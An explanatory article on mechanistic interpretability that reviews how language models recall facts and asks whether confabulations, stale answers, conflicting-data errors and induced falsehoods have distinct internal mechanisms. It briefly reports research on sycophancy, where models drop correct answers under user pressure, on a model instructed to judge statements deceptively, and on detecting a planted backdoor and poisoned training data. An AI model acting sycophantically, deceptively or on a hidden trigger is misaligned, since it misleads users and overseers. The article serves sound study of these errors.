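# Do different kinds of AI falsehood have different internal causes?

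## How a language model recalls a fact and how researchers look inside

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, from which it learns facts, so it can complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". It also produces false statements, often in the same fluent and confident tone as its true ones. Users and developers tend to sort these falsehoods by what they can see or guess from outside: the model made something up, its knowledge was out of date, its training data disagreed, or someone induced it to say something false.

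These labels describe the circumstances of an error, and they may or may not correspond to anything in the computation that produced it. Each kind of error could have its own internal process, all of them could come from one shared failure, or grouping errors by internal cause could produce different categories from the labels. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have begun to gather evidence on this, mostly from open models far smaller than the strongest models of 2026. They usually use the way a model arrives at a correct answer as their baseline.

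### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text in small units called tokens. A token may be a word or part of one. "Colosseum", for example, takes up four tokens in one of Meta's Llama models (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

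A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text: for each token it computes how much weight to give every position up to and including that token, and mixes in what those positions hold. It never reaches forward, so only the last token of a prompt has access to the whole prompt. The feedforward part, or MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there:

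h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, a(l) is what attention adds and m(l) is what the MLP adds. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can break a computation down into the contributions of individual components, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. After the final layer, one more step converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

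A model's facts must be stored somewhere in its weights, the numbers set during training and fixed in use. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a deliberately simple example of how an MLP could store one. If a unit inside the MLP becomes active whenever the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, a single large weight from that unit to an "in San Francisco" feature in the output stores the fact. Real models are more complicated because individual units often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

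### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

The standard account of recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied two open models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (or weights) and GPT-J with 6 billion, on about 1,200 factual prompts each. One example, "Beats Music is owned by", gives a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (ownership), and the model must supply the answer.

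Recall begins in the early layers, at the last token of the subject, where the hidden state accumulates general information about the company. This information cannot yet be specific to ownership, because the words "is owned by" come later in the prompt and attention does not include later tokens. Geva and colleagues measured this accumulation by translating the hidden state into vocabulary tokens and counting how many of the top 50 also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Zeroing out the early MLP contributions at that position reduced the share by about 88 percent, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30 percent.

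Attention in the middle layers then carries information to the last token of the prompt, here "by", where the model makes its prediction. The relation, which is what the prompt asks for, reaches this token before the information about Beats Music does. Blocking the last token's attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 percent, and blocking its attention to the subject, at somewhat later layers, lowered it by up to 60 percent.

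In the upper layers, the model extracts the one attribute needed to complete the prompt. In GPT-2, the eventual answer was the top token in some layer's attention output at the last position for 68.2 percent of the prompts, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP outputs. Attention does more than copy, because the answer ranked on average about 1,000th among the tokens readable from the subject's hidden state just before extraction, and attention moved it to first place.

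The second and third steps overlap slightly. Geva and colleagues describe attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, as both fetching the subject information and picking the answer out of it. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the sequence as enrichment, transfer and then extraction, the most useful form for comparing errors.

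Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so their results don't show whether a wrong answer follows the same route. The route also varies between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, examined 17 models and found the familiar early MLP pattern in the GPT and Llama families. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more. Restoring those attention layers had a large effect, but severing them had very little. Attention's role became clear only with a harsher intervention, which zeroed five consecutive layers at a time. The broad sequence is a reasonable guide to recall in small open models, but the claim that MLPs do the enriching needs to be checked in each model family.

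### Tools that read a signal

Lincroft and colleagues divide the field's methods into observational ones, which read internal states without changing them, and interventional ones, which change a state and measure the effect on the output. Much of the disagreement about truth and falsehood inside models comes from this difference.

The most common observational tool is the linear probe. To build one for truth, a researcher runs many true and false statements through a model, saves the hidden state at a chosen layer, and trains a simple classifier on the labelled results:

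p = σ(w · h + b)

The hidden state is h, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The probe then adds a constant, b, and the function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the statement is true. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction a given state lies.

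A probe that works well shows that the hidden state contains information that predicts the label, but not that the model uses that information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's shortcomings, and Barez and colleagues discuss several. The probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies the property researchers want to detect. A supposed truth probe, for example, might respond to how common the names in a statement are. Later layers may not use the information the probe reads. A flexible enough probe can even succeed by fitting noise. One safeguard is a control task, in which researchers train a second probe on the same inputs with random labels. If the second probe does nearly as well as the first, the first probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

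Researchers usually report the performance of such detectors as AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose a detector scores answers by how likely they are to be false. Three false answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two correct answers score 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a false answer with a correct one, and the false answer scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6). The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if its user sets the threshold for flagging an answer too low.

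Researchers also can't tell from a high score alone what a detector has found. Barez and colleagues describe a model with a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. A linear detector recognised the triggered state with an AUROC above 0.99, although its developers built it from examples that contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. They suspected that triggered and ordinary states were so far apart that many different directions would have separated them.

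The logit lens needs no training. It takes the step that normally converts the final hidden state into token scores and applies it at an earlier layer. This gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped there. Geva and colleagues also used it to translate hidden states into words. Its weakness is that earlier layers may encode information in a different format from the last one. A variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer, though Barez and colleagues warn that this can make intermediate steps look too much like the final output.

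Sparse autoencoders address the problem of units that respond to many things at once. One explanation for that mixing is superposition: the model may represent more features than a hidden state has entries, so that features must share them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each hidden state from only a few of them:

h ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero

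D is the dictionary, and z records which entries are active and how strongly. Researchers then label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it most. For example, an entry that responds to mentions of a particular city is far easier to interpret than a raw unit. But even when the reconstruction is close, the dictionary may not match the model's own computation, and an entry with a convincing label may not affect the answer.

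### Tools that test a cause

Geva and colleagues got the transfer results above by blocking attention, a method they call attention knockout. The researcher sets the attention weight between two positions to zero at one layer, so that no information passes directly between them there, and measures how much the prediction changes. Information may already have crossed at a neighbouring layer, so Geva and colleagues blocked windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Cheang and colleagues later used the same method to sort wrong answers by how strongly they depend on the subject.

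Activation patching replaces an internal value, whereas blocking removes one. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, which a model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". The researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its hidden states, runs the Colosseum prompt normally for comparison, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one hidden state replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. In their example, the swap at layer 20, on the token "Tower", changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", so the saved state was enough to cause the change in that context. The logit lens, applied to the same state, ranked "France" first and "Paris" third, so the readout alone would have been a poor guide to the state's effect.

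Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list other names for activation patching, including causal tracing and interchange intervention, and caution that its results need careful interpretation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, that the choice of metric and the way of corrupting a prompt could change which components appeared to matter. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, used a version that copies values between two models to compare a model trained on contradictory facts with a counterpart trained without the contradictions.

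With steering, the researcher pushes hidden states along a direction while the model generates text:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers can get the direction v from a probe, or by subtracting the average hidden state for one kind of example from the average for another. α sets the strength of the push. If pushing along a supposed truth direction makes a model's answers more accurate, the direction has some causal influence on accuracy. It remains unclear how the direction has this effect, since a push can disturb several features at once, and a direction that works on one dataset often works less well on another.

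Researchers can also delete a direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A large change suggests that the model was using the information encoded in that direction. If behaviour doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because another pathway may hold the same information and take over.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Patching first became prominent as a way to find stored facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) began with prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". They added noise to the subject's tokens, which cut the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Then they restored one hidden state at a time. Restoring the state at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered an average of 8.7 points,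 and MLPs accounted for far more of the effect at that token than attention did. They inferred that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject. To test this, they built ROME, which makes a small change to the weights of one such MLP, and used it to get a model to place the Space Needle in Paris.

The edits worked, but their success is weak evidence of where the model stores facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and tested whether ROME overwrote each fact better at the layers where causal tracing located it. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised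 that only to 94.8 percent. Editing at the usual layers succeeded even for many facts that tracing appeared to place elsewhere.

Causal tracing identifies hidden states that carry information about the answer during a particular run. An edit only has to change the output, which it can do at a point where the original fact was never stored. Hase and colleagues did find one version of the editing task in which tracing results were related to editing success, but even there, editing a fixed early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. This calls for some caution when using heat maps of layers to study falsehoods. Two errors may depend on the same middle layers simply because most factual answers pass through them. Showing that the errors share a mechanism requires examining what those layers compute in each case.

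## The four kinds of falsehood and what a distinct mechanism would be

Researchers have to group errors before they can compare the computations behind different errors. The four usual categories group errors by origin.

A confabulation is a confident wrong answer about a fact the model has no usable knowledge of. The fact may be missing from the training data or appear there too rarely for the model to learn it. A stale answer was once true but is no longer true at the time the question asks about, often because the world has changed since the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Contradictory training data can leave a model with incompatible versions of one fact in its weights, called intra-memory conflict, and the model gives the false version on some prompts. An induced falsehood is one that somebody causes by using a misleading prompt, pressing the model until it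 changes its answer, instructing it to lie, or planting false documents in its training data.

These definitions depend on dates, on the contents of the training data or on what someone typed earlier, so nobody can apply them by looking at the sentence alone. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team whose coach was A until 2020, B until 2023 and C from then on. Suppose two models, asked who coaches the team in 2026, both name A. If a model's training data ends in 2022, the paper calls its answer "stale recall", because the coach has changed since the cutoff. If the data ends in 2024, the paper calls the same answer an "anachronism", because C already had the job at the cutoff. Both answers are stale in the broad sense, but only the model with the later cutoff could have learned the right one.

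Other schemes also classify falsehoods by circumstance. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) groups errors by the stage at which they arise (data, training, or inference, when the finished model produces text). These groups overlap, since gaps in the data can combine with unstable sampling. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) sorted 3,000 test questions by why a model would be unlikely to know the answer. The question might concern an invented entity, an event after the training cutoff, a very obscure fact, or a value missing from a document supplied with the question. Labels like these help developers choose a remedy. Giving a model newer documents can correct an outdated answer, but it won't stop the model from agreeing with an insistent user.

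### One false sentence, several histories

Elbadry and colleagues also report a real case in which they asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain (PSG) in 2026, and it answered "Tuchel". The right answer is Luis Enrique, who took over in July 2023 (Foot01, *PSG : L'inquiétante demande de Luis Enrique à ses agents*, 2026) and was still in charge in December 2026 (White, *PSG boss Luis Enrique preparing for shock Barcelona return*, 2026). Elbadry and colleagues put the model's cutoff at September 2022 and class the answer as stale recall, meaning Tuchel had already left by then. The training data therefore probably included some articles that named Tuchel and others that named a successor.

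Even an apparently simple stale answer can have more than one cause. A model that names Tuchel as PSG's current coach may have learned only the old fact, because most of its training text about PSG's coach dates from his time there. Or it may have learned both the old fact and a newer one, and give the old one because more articles repeated it. In the second case the two categories overlap, because the answer is stale and also results from contradictory training data, even though every article was correct when its author wrote it.

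A newer model that had learned about Luis Enrique might produce the same sentence by agreeing with a user who kept insisting that Tuchel was still in charge. That would be an induced falsehood. If someone had planted fake articles about Tuchel's return in the training data, recall might work exactly as it does for a true fact, because the model would be reproducing what it had learned. A model that knew nothing about PSG's coaches might name Tuchel simply because he is a famous coach, which would make the answer a confabulation.

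An investigator with enough access could often tell these histories apart by repeating the question without the user's pressure or by searching the training data. This would identify the kind of falsehood but not what happened inside the model. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues, in the related case of lying, that observed behaviour alone cannot identify a deceptive mechanism, and that a false statement the prompt already explains is not evidence that the model has a deceptive goal of its own.

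### Three tests for confabulation

Researchers use "confabulation" in incompatible ways, which makes studies harder to compare. The word comes from medicine, where it describes false accounts that patients with brain damage give to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices of tokens. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. They exclude consistent errors caused by wrong training data.

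*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) nearly reverses this. It defines a confabulation as an answer that stays wrong under every equivalent phrasing, instruction and sampling setting tested, without the model ever expressing uncertainty. If any of these variations produces the right answer, the paper calls the error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a question used in psychology, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People answer "two" even though they know the ark was Noah's. By this test, the sotorasib error is a semantic illusion whenever the model's original answer is wrong and another sample is right.

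Kim and colleagues' labels also depend on which prompts they try. Trying another phrasing can change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so they treat their count of confabulations as an upper limit. Telling the model it could say "I don't know" cut the share of errors labeled as confabulations from 36 to 4 percent.

Elbadry and colleagues compare answers with a historical record. They call an answer a confabulation if the fact has changed since the model's cutoff and the model names someone who is not in the recorded list of office holders. They point out that an answer could also get this label because the list has a gap or because two versions of a name were not matched.

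For a model with a 2022 cutoff that never expresses doubt about who coaches PSG in 2026, the three definitions agree on only one of these four patterns:

| Pattern of answers | Confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues? | For Kim and colleagues? | For Elbadry and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tuchel" every time, under every phrasing | No | Yes | No |
| The same person every time, who never coached PSG | No | Yes | Yes |
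| A different person each time, none of whom ever coached PSG | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone who never coached PSG at first, then "Luis Enrique" on another run | Yes | No | Yes |

None of these tests detects missing knowledge directly. Answers may vary because the model has learned a fact only weakly. An answer that stays wrong under every phrasing may come from false information the model learned well. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge, which leads to arbitrary or inconsistent answers. But a model can also repeat the same baseless guess every time. A finding about confabulations in one study may therefore not apply to confabulations in another.

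### What would make a mechanism distinct

"Mechanism" needs as much care. The claim that two kinds of falsehood have distinct mechanisms can mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

1. A probe can tell the two kinds apart from the model's hidden states.
2. The difference has its own direction, separate from properties such as confidence.
3. Different components, such as attention heads or MLP layers, carry the two kinds.
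4. One intervention changes the first kind and spares the second, and another does the reverse.

A probe that distinguishes two kinds of falsehood is weak evidence that the model has a separate direction for either one. Suppose a model has a direction for confidence, on which stale answers score 0.8 on average and confabulations score 0.3. A probe could separate them using confidence alone, even if the model represented nothing about staleness.

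To look for a separate direction, researchers often compare the weights of two probes using their cosine:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) applied this method to probes for six properties in five models. The average cosine, ignoring sign, was below 0.06 in every model, which the paper takes to confirm that the properties are structurally independent. But one shared direction accounted for 68 to 97 percent of the variation among the raw differences between groups, apparently because those differences all reflected a change to the prompt. Low cosines are also common in large spaces. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.016, ignoring sign.

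Perpendicular probes can even give strongly related scores. Take hidden states with only two entries, x and y, and two probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The probes are perpendicular, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. On four hidden states they give these scores:

| Hidden state (x, y) | Probe A: x + y | Probe B: x − y |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| (3, −1) | 2 | 4 |
| (−3, 1) | −2 | −4 |
| (−3, −1) | −4 | −2 |

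Both columns average zero, and the squares in each add up to 40. The products of the paired scores add up to 32, so the correlation is 32/40, or 0.8. The scores are correlated because the states vary much more in x than in y, and both probes use x. Probes that are not orthogonal can also have uncorrelated scores. If probe B had weights (1, −9), its scores would be −6, 12, −12 and 6, which have no correlation with probe A's, although the cosine between the two probes would be −0.62.

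Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this with a cosine that takes account of how the hidden states vary:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. In the example, x has a variance of 9 and y a variance of 1, so the corrected cosine for the two perpendicular probes is (9 − 1)/10, again 0.8. Ying and colleagues trained truth probes on one kind of statement and tested them on others in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The corrected cosine accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well the probes transferred, and the ordinary cosine accounted for 56 percent.

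A probe's weights also need not point along the actual difference between two groups, because the probe may give weight to an entry only to help cancel noise in another. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares 150 probes with the differences between the averages of the groups they separate. The typical cosine was only about 0.3 in a Llama model and 0.2 in a Qwen model. Low cosines between probes are therefore not enough to show that the model uses separate directions.

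Even if a kind of falsehood has its own direction, that direction may not come from separate components, because a single MLP layer can write along many directions. In the models that Elbadry and colleagues studied, a probe could distinguish stale recall from confabulation, but the MLP layers contributed to both kinds of answer in nearly the same pattern. They compared whole layers, so they could have missed differences within them.

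Finding the components responsible is difficult too, because an edit can succeed in places that have no special role. Hase and colleagues showed this for stored facts, and *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) showed it for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a small open model. An earlier method used probes to choose 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, then steered them to make its answers more truthful. When Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could for each set of heads, 16 random heads often worked as well as the chosen 16. The random heads had much less effect when steered with the earlier method, which had seemed to confirm the choice. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 heads one at a time and found five that each worked as well as the chosen 16, none of which had a high probe score.

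Even if different components carry the two kinds of falsehood, changing the components for one kind may not affect that kind alone. Another part of the model may take over, or both kinds may depend on a later step that the change disrupts. The information the components carry may also have little influence on the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this last possibility with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model instructed to judge factual statements deceptively. They split the model's hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder. They then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

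Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped up to 27 percent of the model's answers. Removing features that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12 percent against 8.5. Most flips went from "True" to "False" regardless of the facts, so the shared features influenced the answer without making the model more honest.

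### Changing one kind and sparing the other

The strongest test is the double dissociation, which comes from neuropsychology. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic example: damage to Broca's area of the brain makes it harder to produce speech, while damage to Wernicke's area makes it harder to understand speech. A single intervention isn't enough, because if one kind of falsehood is easier to change, many interventions will affect it more than the other, even if the two share a mechanism. A second intervention that affects the other kind more makes that explanation much less likely.

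Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) applied this standard to language models in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's mistaken view or abandoning a correct answer under pressure, though they also include agreement on matters of opinion. In their factual cases, the model corrects a false claim, then accepts it when the user pushes back. In their opinion cases, it stays neutral at first, then endorses the user's view. They built a steering direction from each kind of case and tested each direction on both kinds.

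In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering with the matching direction moved the rate of factual sycophancy over a range of 22 percentage points and the rate of opinion sycophancy over a range of 59. Swapping the directions reduced these ranges to 11 and 19 points, respectively. Each direction had a larger effect on its own kind of sycophancy but also affected the other, so this is only a partial double dissociation. In Gemma-3-12B-IT, each direction worked about equally well on both kinds, and the two directions were closely aligned, with a cosine of 0.84 (compared with −0.11 in Llama). Two behaviours may therefore share a representation in one model and have more distinct ones in another.

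Even a clean double dissociation would not prove that two kinds of falsehood have distinct mechanisms. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a small neural network that produces apparent double dissociations although it has only one mechanism. Its performance varies along a bell curve, and the apparent dissociations are the extreme cases expected at either end. A researcher could get the same false result by trying hundreds of layers, directions and steering strengths on a language model and reporting the two interventions with the most opposite effects. Choosing the interventions on one set of questions and testing them on another would reduce this risk.

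### Three candidate answers

One possible answer is that each category of falsehood has its own mechanism. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish arbitrary errors from learned misconceptions, lies told in pursuit of a reward and systematic failures of reasoning, and describe these as different mechanisms with similar symptoms. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), from their research group OATML at Oxford, argues that there is no reason to expect one mechanism behind every way of being wrong. These falsehoods do have different origins, and a detector that looks for varying answers will miss an error that the model repeats every time. But different origins don't show that the computations differ, since a model could recall a false statement it learned from bad data in the same way as a true one. If each category does have its own mechanism, it should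 be possible to change stale answers without affecting confabulations, and to change confabulations without affecting stale answers.

Another possibility is that the model makes the same mistake in every category, answering when it should hold back. Şenol and colleagues summarise an argument by Kalai and colleagues that training and testing encourage this. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero. A model that learns from such scores will tend to guess whatever the reason for its ignorance. This offers a single explanation for wrong answers about invented entities, recent events and obscure facts. It is less clear how the argument would explain a stale answer that the model has strong grounds to treat as correct,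 or a lie that a user requested. The argument also explains why models learn to guess, but it doesn't show that all guesses depend on the same components. If one internal failure is responsible, an intervention that makes the model hold back more should reduce several kinds of falsehood together.

The remaining possibility is that models have distinct kinds of error, but ones that don't match the familiar categories. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by whether the model knows the correct answer and how certain it is of the wrong one. It calls a wrong answer an error despite knowledge if the same model answers the question correctly under other, equivalent prompts. The "Tuchel" answer shows how this regroups the familiar categories. A model that never learned about Luis Enrique lacks the knowledge, whether it repeats an old fact, invents an answer or recalls a planted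 one. A model that knows about Luis Enrique but names Tuchel after reading conflicting articles, or under pressure from a user, makes an error despite knowledge. Stale answers could be either kind, depending on whether the model ever learned the newer fact.

Simhi and colleagues tested the division by steering three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards correct answers. They expected this to work only where a model already had the knowledge. Steering reduced errors made despite knowledge by as much as 22 percent and errors from missing knowledge by less than 8 percent. This supports their division, but it is only half of a double dissociation, because they did not find an intervention that mainly reduced errors from missing knowledge.

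Each of these answers could be right about a different stage of the computation. An old article and an insistent user might bring up Tuchel's name by separate routes, and the same later step might then fail to stop the model from giving it. Finding a signal that two kinds of falsehood share also does not rule out another signal that separates them. Ying and colleagues found some truth directions that worked across all the kinds of statement they tested and others that worked for only one.

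## Confabulation: answering without the knowledge

A model that lacks a fact can still answer the question, or it can decline. Developers train chat models to decline, and most of what researchers know about confabulation comes from studying what determines whether a model answers or declines. In the best-supported account, a chat model tends to decline by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress this tendency. When the name is familiar but the model lacks the fact, these features still suppress the tendency, and the model gives a plausible answer instead of declining.

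### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such features in Google's open Gemma 2 models. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and had the models complete statements about them. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They dropped everything in between. Then they used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active at the last token of the name for one group and inactive for the other:

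s = f(unknown) − f(known)

Here f is the share of entities in a group that activate the feature. A feature active on 70 percent of unknown players and 10 percent of known ones would score 0.6. Ferrando and colleagues took each feature's lowest score across the four types of entity and picked the feature for which this was highest. This ruled out features that worked for only one type, such as films. They picked a feature for known entities in the same way.

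The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. One was active on known entities such as LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and another on unknown ones such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. Features for unknown entities were also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline almost every time. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown when it would otherwise have declined. When they altered the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction,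 refusals fell sharply. The features came from the base model, the version without chat training, which suggests that chat training repurposed an existing signal. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

The same features also influence recall. The attention heads that carry a subject's attributes to the last token gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity direction reduced that weight even for known names. An unfamiliar name may therefore both encourage a refusal and weaken the step that normally carries a fact to the answer.

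### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a fuller version of this circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model, replacing its MLP units with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and mapped how these features influenced one another on individual prompts. They then tested the resulting hypotheses by changing features in the original model.

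One prompt used a name the model did not recognise, Michael Batkin. Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without a chat format, the model continued with "Pickleball". Asked the same thing as a chat question, it apologised and declined to answer. In the chat version, features related to sports promoted naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promoted an apology more strongly. The "can't answer" features received input from features that are active in chats generally, which is why Lindsey and colleagues describe declining as the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened the "can't answer" features further.

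When the question named Michael Jordan instead of Batkin, features for known entities and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues raised the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model also answered, naming a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Lowering the same features on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

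Raising the unfamiliar-name features unexpectedly failed to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and the successful interventions needed strengths far above the features' normal values. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they captured only part of the mechanism. Their evidence also comes from selected cases, and they estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

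### A familiar name and a missing fact

The circuit may explain how the model can confabulate even though its default is to decline. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers who ran the study. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and no known-answer features were active for Batson. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the known-answer features strongly enough on the Karpathy question, the model declined that question too. Recognising Karpathy's name seems to have partly suppressed the refusal, even though the model could not supply a correct paper.

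Familiarity and knowledge do differ on a larger scale. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied four Polish models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, using 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four domains. A probe separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly at every model size, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Simpler measures of how concentrated the models' activity was also separated famous names from obscure real ones, so the models were not merely reacting to odd-looking invented names.

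Brzezinka sampled five answers from each model about each of the 42 famous athletes and had another model grade them. The number of athletes for whom all five answers passed a strict test ranged from none for the smallest model to 19 for the largest. A more lenient test, which tolerated omissions and answers cut off by the length limit, raised these counts to 6 and 33. Across 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the models refused twice and hedged once. So a model can have a clear signal of familiarity long before it has reliable facts, and can have it without using it to decline or hedge.

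### Whether the model uses these features

Steering is weaker evidence for the circuit than it first appears. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state, which may affect the output in ways the feature never does in normal use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the experiment on the same features in the small Gemma chat model. Steering raised the refusal rate on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33 to 79 percent. But when they set the unknown-entity feature at the name's last token to a value near the top of its natural range, refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. Raising it at the same token to the extreme value that steering reaches added 12 points.

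They then swapped feature values between 148 matched pairs of questions, each with one known and one unknown entity. The model declined 27.7 points more often on the unknown ones. To measure how much of this gap a feature carries, they copied its value from the unknown question into the known one and calculated:

share carried = rise in refusals after copying / natural gap in refusals

The unknown-entity feature accounted for 12 percent of the gap, or a little over 3 points, and the known-entity feature accounted for 5 percent. Neither result was clearly different from zero.

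Another of their tests used pairs of names for the same thing, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and BFP4F for a video game. Across 500 pairs, using the more common name in a question raised the model's accuracy by an average of 11.2 points. Copying the entire hidden state from the common name into the prompt with the rare one reproduced nearly all of the gain, but copying only the known-entity feature reproduced none of it.

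A broader direction affected refusals more than the single published feature did, though unevenly. Che and Li computed it by subtracting the average internal state for known entities from the average for unknown ones. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, copying the unknown-entity position along this direction into questions about known entities reproduced 89 percent of the gap in refusals, while the reverse swap removed only 7 percent. In Gemma, the figures were 27 and 61 percent. Later components may compensate when an edit removes the signal, which could explain the mismatch. The results fit a model in which familiarity affects refusals through several routes, and they are evidence against treating the single published feature as the switch.

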